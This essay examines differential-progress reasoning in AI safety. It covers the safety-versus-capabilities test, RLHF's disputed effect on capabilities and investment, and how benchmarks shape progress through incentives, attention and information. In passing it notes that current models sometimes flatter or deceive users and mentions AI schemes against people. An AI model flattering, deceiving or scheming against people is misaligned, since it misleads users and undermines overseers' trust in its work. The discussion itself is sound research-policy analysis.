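# Differential-progress reasoning: why it fits training methods better than measurements

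## The safety-versus-capabilities test and the two kinds of research it is applied to

Differential-progress reasoning is a way of judging research in fields that produce both dangers and protections. The rule is that protections should advance faster than the capabilities that create the dangers. In artificial intelligence, the protections are whatever makes models less likely to do harm, and the capabilities are the models' general abilities, such as reasoning and planning. A model that is better at these could do more damage if it went wrong or someone misused it. Some AI safety researchers use this reasoning to choose their projects and to argue about which projects count as safety research.

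### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the general idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), an essay on dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that if a technology is feasible and very profitable, somebody will probably develop it, because a world of many independent states cannot fully enforce a ban. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, and Bostrom thought this might be true of ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation involving a self-replicating weapon could destroy humanity. Governments and funders can still influence how fast each technology is developed, and so perhaps which comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He called this policy differential technological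 development.

In biology, for example, Bostrom advised promoting vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons and the means of spreading them for as long as possible. Even a temporary delay helps, because the weapons do less harm if vaccines are already stockpiled when they arrive. In his view, an advance that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes it. A project therefore has to help defence more than it helps attack.

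Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, later sorted protective technologies into defensive, safety and substitute technologies. Anders Sandberg explains the differences in *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter that draws on their paper. A defensive technology limits the damage from a dangerous thing without changing it, as a universal vaccine against a whole class of viruses would. A safety technology changes the dangerous thing itself. For example, biologists might build a deliberate weak point into an organism they have modified. A substitute technology does the same job as the dangerous thing with less risk.

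The policy assumes that someone can predict whether a technology will do more good than harm, but Sandberg's chapter describes a case where officials misjudged one. In the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. Sandberg still thinks some technologies can be judged in advance, since solar power is fairly obviously good on balance and a new long-lived poison is fairly obviously bad. He expects the approach to work best for protective technologies that act mainly through direct effects, and less well for technologies with indirect effects and for general-purpose technologies, of which AI is one of the clearest examples.

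### Why AI safety researchers took it up

Bostrom's essay listed superintelligence, an AI far beyond human intellect, among the technologies to speed up, because such a system could help against the other dangers. Safety researchers have since applied his idea to AI itself. They worry about the order of discoveries within one field, because a very powerful model might arrive before anyone knows how to make one safe. Sandberg reports that people who work on alignment (the project of giving AI systems aims compatible with human flourishing) clearly want safety methods to advance faster than capability methods.

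*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes capabilities, deployment and revenues as rising faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that do AI research. Automation could speed up both safety and capabilities work, but safety work may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. If so, that counts in favour of benchmarks, because better measurement looks like very useful safety work where poor measurement holds safety back.

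A vaccine protects people without changing the virus, but much technical safety work changes the AI model itself, and a change that makes a model safer can also make it more powerful. One example in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is training a model on people's preferences among its answers. Developers do this partly so that the model will do what people want, but people prefer smarter models, so the training also pushes the model to become smarter. Work on truthfulness can have the same effect. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right (accuracy), by matching its confidence to how often it is right (calibration), or by asserting only what it believes (honesty). Greater accuracy is greater capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to others.

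Capabilities research can also improve safety. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data, makes models more accurate, but also more robust and easier to monitor. A researcher who reports a better safety score may therefore have achieved only what ordinary progress would have achieved anyway.

### The test and its terms

Under the safety-versus-capabilities test, safety research should improve safety more than it improves general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave the test its best-known form as a question in their "x-risk sheet" (the x is for "existential"), a questionnaire that researchers can fill in for their own papers: "How does this improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?" They draw explicitly on Bostrom, citing his essay where they say that safety researchers can improve safety "differentially".

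A model's general capabilities are its accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems, and its ability to make a series of decisions in typical environments. The word "typical" excludes tasks that a mathematician could define but nobody would want done. The questionnaire's checklist is more concrete and includes prediction, classification, data compression and planning. It also includes helpfulness, informativeness and carrying out clear instructions, so much of what makes a chatbot pleasant to use counts as general capability.

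A capabilities externality is a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with three models. Models B and C both do better than the starting model, A, on some safety measure, but only C is also more capable. B is a clear improvement over A. It is hard to say whether C is, because its added capability might help it avoid accidents or might make the accidents worse.

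The test's proponents think that capability has a mixed effect on safety, not that it is bad, and that plenty of people are already working on it. Safety researchers therefore do best to supply what would not have come by default. The milder version of the test requires work to improve the balance, or "so to speak" the ratio, between safety and capabilities. The hedge is fair, since the two have no common unit. The stricter version is for more cautious researchers, who try to avoid capabilities externalities altogether.

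### Training methods and benchmarks

A training method is a procedure that changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and so changes its behaviour. Adversarial training, one of the cases for which Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in their questionnaire, is an example. An image classifier can make serious mistakes when someone alters a picture in tiny ways chosen to fool it. In adversarial training, an automated attacker looks for the worst such alterations while the classifier is still learning, and the classifier learns from the altered pictures. This produces a different classifier, which an experimenter can compare with one that was not trained this way.

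A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare models. Running a benchmark produces a score but doesn't change the model's weights. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, accurately describes such evaluations as "a common measurement instrument".

Many benchmarks measure an ability, such as answering graduate-level science questions. Some measure a propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful, and the Singapore Consensus lists harder tests of offensive cyber ability among its priorities. Such a test is intended as safety research, but it is also a collection of hacking problems.

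### What a benchmark project releases

The people behind a benchmark usually publish four things: the tasks, a grader, a baseline agent, and scores for current models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a task in its January 2026 engineering guidance as a single test that specifies what the model receives and what counts as success. A trial is one attempt at the task, and evaluators run several because a model's output varies from one run to the next. The grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the attempt. It only has to compare the model's choice with the right one when the question is multiple-choice, but the grader for an open-ended question is often another language model working from a rubric, which can misjudge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a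 body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

A baseline agent is a simple working system that attempts the tasks, typically a model connected to software that lets it act. Later users can run it on the first day and try to beat its performance. Evaluators learn little about a model's abilities from a clumsy prompt, so those who want to know its limits adjust prompts and settings until it performs well. The network's guide calls this capability elicitation and defines it as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training. This slightly qualifies the statement that a benchmark leaves the model alone, because whoever finds a better prompt has learned how to get more out of the model, even if its weights stay the same.

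Newcomers can use current models' scores to judge whether 10% is a weak or strong result, and other evaluators can use them to check their own runs. The scores also show when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score too similarly for it to distinguish them any longer.

*Jiminy Cricket*, another of the cases in Hendrycks and Mazeika, has most of these parts. Its tasks are 25 text-based adventure games. Annotators went through each game's source code and marked the morality of the possible actions (killing is bad, acts of kindness are good), and those marks determine an agent's score. The researchers compared various agents on the games. The same paper therefore contains a way to measure immoral behaviour and a method they developed for reducing it, which they called an artificial conscience.

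### Three questions about benchmarks

The questionnaires for these two projects contain very different answers to the central question. The answer for adversarial training is based on facts about the models. The method makes them more resistant to attack, but it lowers their accuracy on ordinary pictures and requires much more computation for training. The answer for *Jiminy Cricket* is largely a claim about what other researchers will have to work with. Its games overlap with an existing collection called Jericho, so the project provides few new settings for developing the raw abilities of agents that play text games. The only contribution to capabilities listed in the questionnaire is a change the researchers made to a software library so that they could finish their experiments in reasonable time. The change made generating text with GPT-2, an early language model, more efficient.

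A benchmark produces a score and does not change the model, so comparing the model before and after running it would show no difference in safety or capabilities. It is therefore not obvious whether a benchmark passes the safety-versus-capabilities test, fails it, or falls outside it.

If the test applies to benchmarks, must it also count how other people use them? Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves value benchmarks largely for what others do in response, because a good benchmark makes a research goal concrete and can get a whole community working on it. A company may also use the same published tasks to train a stronger model.

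Funders and reviewers have to decide whether to label a benchmark "safety research", even if they can't say how it will affect the balance between safety and capabilities. The international network that wrote the guide on automated evaluation used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its name now includes the words "measurement", "evaluation" and "science". The guide is for evaluators whose results will help businesses and governments decide how best to adopt AI.

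## Why the test works on a training method, and where it strains

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers who claim to improve safety more than capabilities to support the claim with two measurements. The first is how much their method improves a safety metric, such as a classifier's accuracy on images that an attacker has altered. The second is how the method affects correlates of general capabilities, which are scores that tend to rise with a model's broad competence. Examples include the reward an agent earns in Atari games and a model's accuracy at classifying photographs in the ImageNet dataset. Researchers can then compare the two results to see whether they improved the balance between safety and capabilities.

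The second measurement is narrower than the question it is meant to answer. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities", which, taken literally, includes any later use of the method by anyone. A score on Atari or ImageNet measures only the method's effect on the models in the experiment.

### Comparing a method with the trend

In Hendrycks and Mazeika's illustration, model B improved only in safety, while model C improved in both safety and capabilities. To judge C, a researcher needs to know how much a capability gain of that size usually improves safety.

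Hendrycks and Mazeika plot this relationship for anomaly detection, the task of identifying inputs unlike a model's training data. For example, a classifier trained to recognise animals should flag a picture of a circuit board rather than confidently label it as an animal. An anomaly detector gives each picture a strangeness score. Researchers grade the detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary picture. Random guessing scores 50%, and a detector that always ranks the anomaly higher scores 100%.

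On the plot, classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to detect anomalies better. Extending the trend line to perfect accuracy gives an AUROC of only about 88%. Given an ordinary picture and an anomaly, a classifier that never mislabelled an ordinary photograph would still score the ordinary picture as more anomalous about one time in eight. The real relationship may bend before that point, but the extrapolation suggests that better classifiers alone won't solve the problem.

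Someone who improves anomaly detection only by making a classifier more accurate has moved along the line relating the two. To contribute more than that, a method has to lift a model above the line. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in their questionnaire for one candidate, outlier exposure, which trains a detector on a varied collection of real-world anomalies. The detector then becomes much better at spotting kinds of anomaly absent from its training data, and they judge that improving this skill has little effect on general capabilities.

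In a hypothetical example, each extra point on a capabilities benchmark comes with 1.2 extra points on a safety metric across existing models. Method B adds 10 safety points and 0.2 capability points. The trend predicts a safety gain of 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, so B beats the trend by 9.76. Method C also adds 10 safety points, but with 8 capability points. The trend predicts 1.2 × 8 = 9.6, so C beats the trend by only 0.4. Reporting only the safety metric would make the two methods look equally good.

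C's larger gain in safety than in capabilities, 10 points against 8, is little evidence that it passes the test, because the two scales have different units and rescaling one could reverse the comparison. Subtracting the trend avoids this problem, since the slope converts capability points into safety points, but the result then depends on the slope. This makes the procedure unreliable for a method like C, though it is good at recognising one like B. If the true slope were 1.3, C would fall 0.4 points short of the trend, while B would still beat it by 9.74.

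### What has to be true for the comparison to work

The comparison needs a model from before the method was applied and one from after, with no other difference between them. Researchers must be able to run it before they publish, while they can still withhold the method. The result must also hold, at least roughly, for anyone who applies the method later. Otherwise the published numbers do not predict what the method will do elsewhere.

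Adversarial training meets these conditions well. A developer who adopts it can expect roughly the same gain in robustness, loss of accuracy and increase in training cost that the original researchers found. Hendrycks and Mazeika report that most image classifiers in real use don't use it because of these drawbacks, although researchers are trying to reduce them. The comparison measures how the method changes each model trained with it, but doesn't predict how many models will be, and the method's overall benefit depends on both.

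Even this comparison left out a finding by other researchers that a form of adversarial training improved the overall performance of language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention this in the questionnaire but leave the boxes for capabilities research unticked, partly because the improvement was "not part of this work". They also expected it to be a one-off with little room for further gains. Whether the test should count what other people do with a piece of research is a larger dispute, but researchers already have to decide this for themselves when they fill in the form.

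### Measuring the effects of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of training a model on people's preferences among its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to its language model GPT-3, which it had trained to predict text. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model answered thousands more prompts, and training adjusted its weights to increase the reward model's scores for its answers. The team called the result InstructGPT.

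They did this partly for safety. A model that only predicts text may invent facts or produce abuse, and they wanted one that was helpful, honest and harmless. On a benchmark of questions that tempt models into falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% less toxic language than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When a prompt asked for toxicity, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions, including bad ones.

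InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Safety researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in. The result looks excellent under the two-step procedure, because several safety metrics rose while the usual correlates of capability stayed flat or fell a little.

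The contractors, however, preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to those of the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make a model helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size. The training used less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3. Public benchmarks didn't show this because their designers favour tasks that a program can grade easily, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

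The test's result for RLHF therefore depends on the choice of correlate. RLHF slightly reduces capability as measured by public benchmarks, but greatly increases it as measured by the preferences of people who read the answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika's own checklist supports using preferences, since it counts helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions as general capabilities. But the measurements they suggest, Atari and ImageNet, would detect neither of these capabilities.

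OpenAI ran a similar comparison on a stronger model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards. Some individual scores changed much more, in both directions. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the score on the writing part of the SAT, a college admissions test, fell from 90.9% to 84.1%. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because the way it collected answers probably favours a model that follows instructions. That was sensible for testing what the model knows, but it excluded much of what RLHF improves.

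The effect also varies with the model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, reports that RLHF made small models much worse on a wide variety of evaluations. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on tasks given without examples and did as well as before on tasks given with a few. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models already trained on code. A group that could test only a small model would have concluded that RLHF weakens models, which is wrong for the larger ones.

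### Christiano's defence of RLHF and the objections to it

These measurements concern only the models themselves, so a researcher who compared two models before publishing could not have measured RLHF's wider effects. RLHF helped turn language models into a mass-market product. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that it played a crucial part in the launch of ChatGPT, because earlier chatbots were often offensive and ChatGPT was polite enough to be acceptable to users, governments and the media. He thinks that success helped set off a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. He adds that militaries and criminals can adapt the techniques behind a well-behaved consumer product to build systems with far fewer restraints.

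In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defends the RLHF work he did at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thinks it is hard to make progress on the more difficult alignment problems until someone has implemented the basic solution and can study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a way to learn from expensive human judgements. But he says that improving RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

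Christiano also thinks that work on RLHF did little to speed up AI progress. He argues that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so he expects any capabilities progress they cause by accident to be a small part of the total. His "wild" guess is that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He adds that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, a gap between what models can do and what people realise they can do, so progress would have been slower for a while and then more abrupt.

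One commenter on Christiano's essay estimated a much larger speedup. The commenter thought ChatGPT had brought in about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. The commenter estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, but guessed that it would bring artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) only a week or two closer. The commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly into building such a system.

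They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano thought that a model trained on good example dialogues would have made almost the same impression, because the main novelty was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use. As evidence, he compared two OpenAI models from 2022. He judged text-davinci-003, which was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model, to be only modestly better than its predecessor, text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate highly rated answers. Another commenter warned that the two might also differ in their underlying training data, so outsiders could not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning even though both models were available to the public.

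Another critic argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF was neutral at best if companies would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they would not have. Christiano replied that most science and engineering matters because it makes something happen sooner or differently, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His reply is fair, but it means that judging RLHF requires an estimate of how the field would have developed without it, which we cannot get by testing two models.

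*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a direct reply to Christiano, rejects the idea that a small acceleration hardly matters. It argues that progress compounds, so a small gain early on can bring a catastrophe much closer. It adds that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own small contribution, the total would add up.

A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, objected that compounding makes no difference in the simplest model of exponential growth. Suppose capabilities grow as C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ, where C₀ is the starting level and k the growth rate. A discovery that multiplies capabilities by 1 + ε makes every later level arrive ln(1 + ε)/k sooner. That is how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain, whether the discovery comes early or late. If capabilities double every year, for example, a 1% gain puts them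 about five days ahead of schedule, and they are still about five days ahead a decade later.

The objection defeats an argument that relies only on compounding, but it does not cover a discovery that raises the growth rate k. Nielsen's complaint about RLHF concerns such a discovery, since a successful product attracts money and talent that speed up everything afterwards. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement of how much RLHF raised k.

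### Step-by-step prompting

Some discoveries improve a model's performance without changing its weights. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, for instance by adding "let's think step by step". This looked like a harmless way to elicit capabilities the model already had. According to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that runs on a language model, knew the technique for a few years before it spread. Once it was public, AI companies began training models to reason this way, which made the models significantly more capable. Developers later built reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

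A researcher could have run a before-and-after comparison on the prompt by giving one model the same problems with and without the extra words. This would have shown better reasoning in that model, but not how much more developers could gain by training later models to reason in steps without being asked.

How much the prompt itself contributed is uncertain. According to the essay, the delay between the private discovery and its wide publication "drastically" slowed progress, but a commenter reasonably asked for evidence. Companies with a strong incentive to improve reasoning might have found the same approach soon afterwards. Still, most of the prompt's possible effect on capabilities came through what other people learned from it, so in this respect it resembles a benchmark more than adversarial training.

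### Speeding up the abilities that alignment research needs

Some safety researchers now want to deliberately speed up certain capabilities. They want AI systems to take over much of alignment research, and they think current models are held back by weak philosophical and conceptual reasoning, where there is no answer key. They argue that safety would gain more than it lost if models acquired these skills before becoming dangerous in other ways.

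*Anti-Slop Interventions?* gives a related reason to think that safety and capabilities research have goals in common. It discusses John Wentworth's argument that catastrophe is more likely to come from "slop", AI work that looks good but isn't, than from AI systems that scheme against people. If he is right, making models' work more reliable could serve both safety and capabilities. The essay also says that most research has implications for both, however it is labeled, and concludes that researchers should keep it secret or disclose it carefully.

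A recent argument against this strategy is that alignment and capabilities research have the same bottlenecks. Models that judge evidence poorly, reason badly about messy concepts and fail at tasks without a clear right answer are bad at both. A technique that fixes these weaknesses for philosophy will probably fix them for the design of stronger models too. Training on logic puzzles, for example, has raised models' scores on unrelated mathematics benchmarks. The argument would be much weaker if someone found a technique that worked for one narrow ability in a language model but not for others.

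Better reasoning would not be enough, because people could not safely hand alignment research to a model they did not trust. Current models sometimes flatter or deceive their users. Companies already have strong reasons to make models better at research, so critics of the strategy would rather safety researchers worked directly on trustworthiness. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika made a similar point to colleagues who wanted to advance capabilities in order to study long-term safety problems. They said that many neglected safety problems could already be studied, and that safety researchers could wait for others to supply the capabilities.

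Supporters can reply that a few safety researchers will add little to frontier capabilities, on which companies spend billions. This may be true, but it is harder to argue for people who also say that the abilities they want are neglected and easy to improve, because companies can use those improvements too.

A ratio of safety to capabilities also leaves out time. Suppose some part of alignment research needs 25 years because each step depends on the one before, and dangerous AI is 26 years away. A project that brings dangerous AI two years closer leaves too little time to finish that research, however much other safety research the project produces. International agreements and methods for verifying them may also take years, no matter how many researchers work on them. A project could therefore improve the ratio and still leave people less safe, though these figures are illustrative and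 nobody knows how much alignment work has to happen in sequence.

The two-step procedure is little help here because a benchmark of conceptual reasoning would have to serve as both the safety metric and the correlate of capabilities. Any improvement would count as a gain in both. The hoped-for gain in safety would come later, from alignment research done by the improved models.

### How much the comparison captures

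For adversarial training on images, the before-and-after comparison captures most of what matters, because the method makes classifiers less attractive to use and few developers have adopted it. For RLHF, the comparison captures changes in truthfulness, toxicity and exam scores, and it can capture usefulness if researchers measure it. It misses the investment that followed and the alignment research that RLHF made possible. These effects may well be larger, and experts' estimates of the investment's effect differ by months.

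The gap tends to be widest for the methods that make models most useful, because those are the methods companies adopt, sell and build on. Still, a researcher can learn something about a new training method's direct effect before anyone else has used it, and can discard a method that only follows the trend.

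## How a benchmark changes models through incentives, attention and information

Running a benchmark does not change a model's weights, so a before-and-after comparison shows zero change in both its safety and its general capabilities. The ratio of the two changes is 0/0, which is undefined.

Subtracting the trend is uninformative for benchmarks because they all score zero, whether they measure honesty or skill at designing weapons. If each extra capability point usually comes with 1.2 safety points, running a benchmark, which adds neither, beats the trend by 0 − 1.2 × 0 = 0. Both of these benchmarks would pass the stricter version of the safety-versus-capabilities test, under which researchers avoid capabilities externalities altogether, because running them adds no capability. They would fail the milder version, which requires a project to improve the balance between safety and capabilities,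 because running them adds no safety either.

Any effect must therefore come from what people do after publication. Developers may compete for a higher score. Funders and researchers may become interested in the skill the benchmark measures and start working on it. Developers may also learn where their models fail, while regulators, investors and the public learn what the models can do. These effects on incentives, attention and information often occur together, but each depends on different people to change a model, and different things can stop it.

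### Competing for a score

A benchmark gives a developer an incentive when people the developer cares about, such as customers, journalists or the reviewers of scientific papers, start comparing models by it and rewarding higher scores. The developer then has to decide that a better score is worth the expense, and its engineers have to find a change in training that raises it. Even then, general capabilities rise only if the change also helps with work outside the benchmark. It may not, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that models' scores on familiar programming tasks fall when the tasks are slightly altered.

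The best-known evidence that organisations rearrange their work around a published number comes from American law schools. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examined how the schools responded to the annual rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*, drawing on more than a hundred interviews with administrators and faculty. Many deans disliked the rankings but could not ignore them, because applicants and employers used them. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high admissions test scores, which counted towards the ranking. They also spent heavily on brochures for the academics who rated other schools' reputations. Some put weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose students the magazine did not count at the time, and some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs to improve their employment figures.

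Espeland and Sauder called this reactivity, meaning that people change their behaviour because they are being measured. Small, nearly meaningless differences in rank influenced where good students applied, so some of the differences became real. The study is strong evidence that a measurement can change organisations that never asked to be measured, though it can't show how the schools would have developed without the rankings. Several of the responses improved a school's figures without improving its teaching, just as an AI developer can raise a model's score without making the model more capable.

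Academic AI researchers work under a similar pressure. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews with people who use benchmarks in research, product development and policy. One said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published, and another said that the academic goal is "to just push the number higher". People in product and policy also treated a higher score as a sign of relative improvement, but they wanted more evidence before calling a model good enough. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that even researchers who care mainly about social benefit will probably have to express their aims as benchmark results.

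It is harder to judge how much benchmarks influence the large AI companies. An employee of one said in an online discussion that outsiders exaggerate how much the companies care about benchmark results, because ordinary users choosing between products don't know or care about them. That is plausible for consumer chatbots, but the argument is weaker for investors and corporate customers, who have more reason to look at comparisons.

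### Moving money and researchers

A benchmark can also draw people towards a skill without anyone competing for the top score. For example, a funder may notice that a problem now looks tractable, or a graduate student may choose it for a thesis. This changes models only if the resulting research produces an improvement that companies adopt. Even then, there is no net gain in capabilities if the new researchers would have made equally useful contributions elsewhere.

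Sponsors have long created benchmarks to attract research to problems that interest them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) reports that NIST spent more than $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on FERET, a facial recognition challenge meant to encourage research on a technology that interested the US Department of Defense. Netflix ran a prize from 2006 to 2009 to improve its film recommendations. A shared task can also narrow a field. In the 1960s, chess led AI researchers to concentrate on searching many moves ahead, because that was the most effective way to win games.

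Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that machine-learning researchers concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a single dominant benchmark favours methods that already suit its quirks. Koch and Peterson think this partly explains why several older approaches to AI faded after the deep learning boom of about 2014. As *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their argument, the usual benchmarks suited deep learning, whose scores developers can reliably raise with larger models and more data. Deep learning may have displaced those approaches mostly because it worked, so it is hard to say how much the benchmarks contributed.

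A more recent example is the graph of time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete about half the time. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's measurements when they told readers that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who had written one of METR's tasks, argues that the graph has probably attracted more venture funding to AI, because venture capitalists tend to follow each other.

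The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a computer chip. Gordon Moore, a chip-company founder, said in 2000 that the law had become partly self-fulfilling because chip companies accepted the curve as the normal rate of progress and invested enough to keep up with it. If AI companies treat the time-horizon trend the same way, METR is helping to cause the progress it measures, even if no company trains on its tasks.

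A commenter objected that METR published the graph in March 2025, after the release of the models whose progress it described, so it could not have influenced them. That is true of the models in the original trend, but the graph could have influenced later ones. The commenter also argued that scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's abilities and the resources used to build it, don't depend on anyone's will. But people decide how much to spend on those resources, and the concern in the essay is that the graph affects this decision.

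Elsewhere, a METR researcher, speaking personally, gave a better reply to similar worries. The researcher argued that if the graph's main effect were increased investment in AI that builds better AI, companies would be asking METR how to make models act more independently, corporate customers would choose models by their time horizons, and company plans would name a time horizon to reach by a certain quarter. The researcher thought the world did not look like that. The absence of these signs is evidence against a large effect on companies' targets, though an investor could read the graph and put money into AI without producing any of these signs. The researcher accepted that publishing such a measurement creates some hype, and said that METR had chosen not to run a leaderboard.

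### Learning what models can and cannot do

A total score is of limited use to engineers, but they can learn a lot from individual failures. If an agent writes good code but doesn't test it, its developer has something specific to fix. The engineers still have to read the failed attempts, identify the cause and find a remedy. A benchmark adds nothing if the company had already found the weakness with its own tests, or if the weakness is obvious and nobody knows how to fix it.

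Outsiders can use the same scores differently. A government may set a rule that applies once models reach a certain level, and a customer may decide not to trust a model with a task. These responses can make models safer, but only if someone has enough influence to make a developer change its plans. Officials may ignore or misunderstand the result, or lack the power to act. A result that leads a government to prepare for powerful AI may also encourage investors to fund its development.

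### Estimating the effect of past benchmarks

Two studies examine how a benchmark affected later progress, one in search engines and one in image recognition, but neither isolates the benchmark's effect.

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is an annual programme that NIST started in 1992. It gave researchers collections of documents, a list of things to search for and judgements of which documents were relevant. The first TREC collections held about 750,000 documents, while the largest collection in common use before then held about 12,000. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), a study that NIST commissioned, surveyed 404 people, 93 of them in the United States. On average, the researchers who answered estimated that people could find information with web search engines 215% faster in 2009 than in 1999, which seems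 to mean in about half the time. They credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. The study concluded that each dollar spent on TREC had brought benefits worth $3.35 to $5.07.

That 32% is an average of researchers' opinions about what would have happened without TREC. Nearly all of the American respondents had used its test collections, and people who have built their careers using a tool may overrate it. Rowe and colleagues also cite a team that ran successive versions of its search system on the original 1992 collection and found improvements of 20% to 25% a year. This is firmer evidence that search got better after TREC began, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to TREC.

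In *How small is big enough?*, Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025) studied CIFAR-10, a 2009 dataset of small labelled pictures in ten categories. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told them that researchers had used it to discover tricks for training deeper networks. Alex Krizhevsky then applied these tricks to the much larger ImageNet dataset to produce AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that marked the turning point for deep learning. Rob Fergus, another researcher they interviewed, wasn't sure that AlexNet would have happened without CIFAR-10, because ImageNet was too large for quick experiments.

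They also surveyed people who had used the dataset. Of the 295 who completed the survey, 76% thought CIFAR-10 had been very or extremely important to deep learning, though only 9.4% of those invited responded. Finally, they analysed 28,393 papers that used labelled image datasets. Papers that named only CIFAR-10 received about 52% more citations in patents than papers that didn't name it, after adjustment for factors such as the number of authors and the year of publication. Papers that named it along with other datasets had no such advantage. When the researchers combined the two groups, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

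The interviews are more persuasive than the citation counts because they describe a specific route from the dataset to a better model. But researchers also trained their networks on CIFAR-10's images, so that route depended partly on its use as training data. Souza and colleagues call their study primarily descriptive. They suggest that future researchers look for cases where a dataset suddenly became available or unavailable for reasons unrelated to the state of the field.

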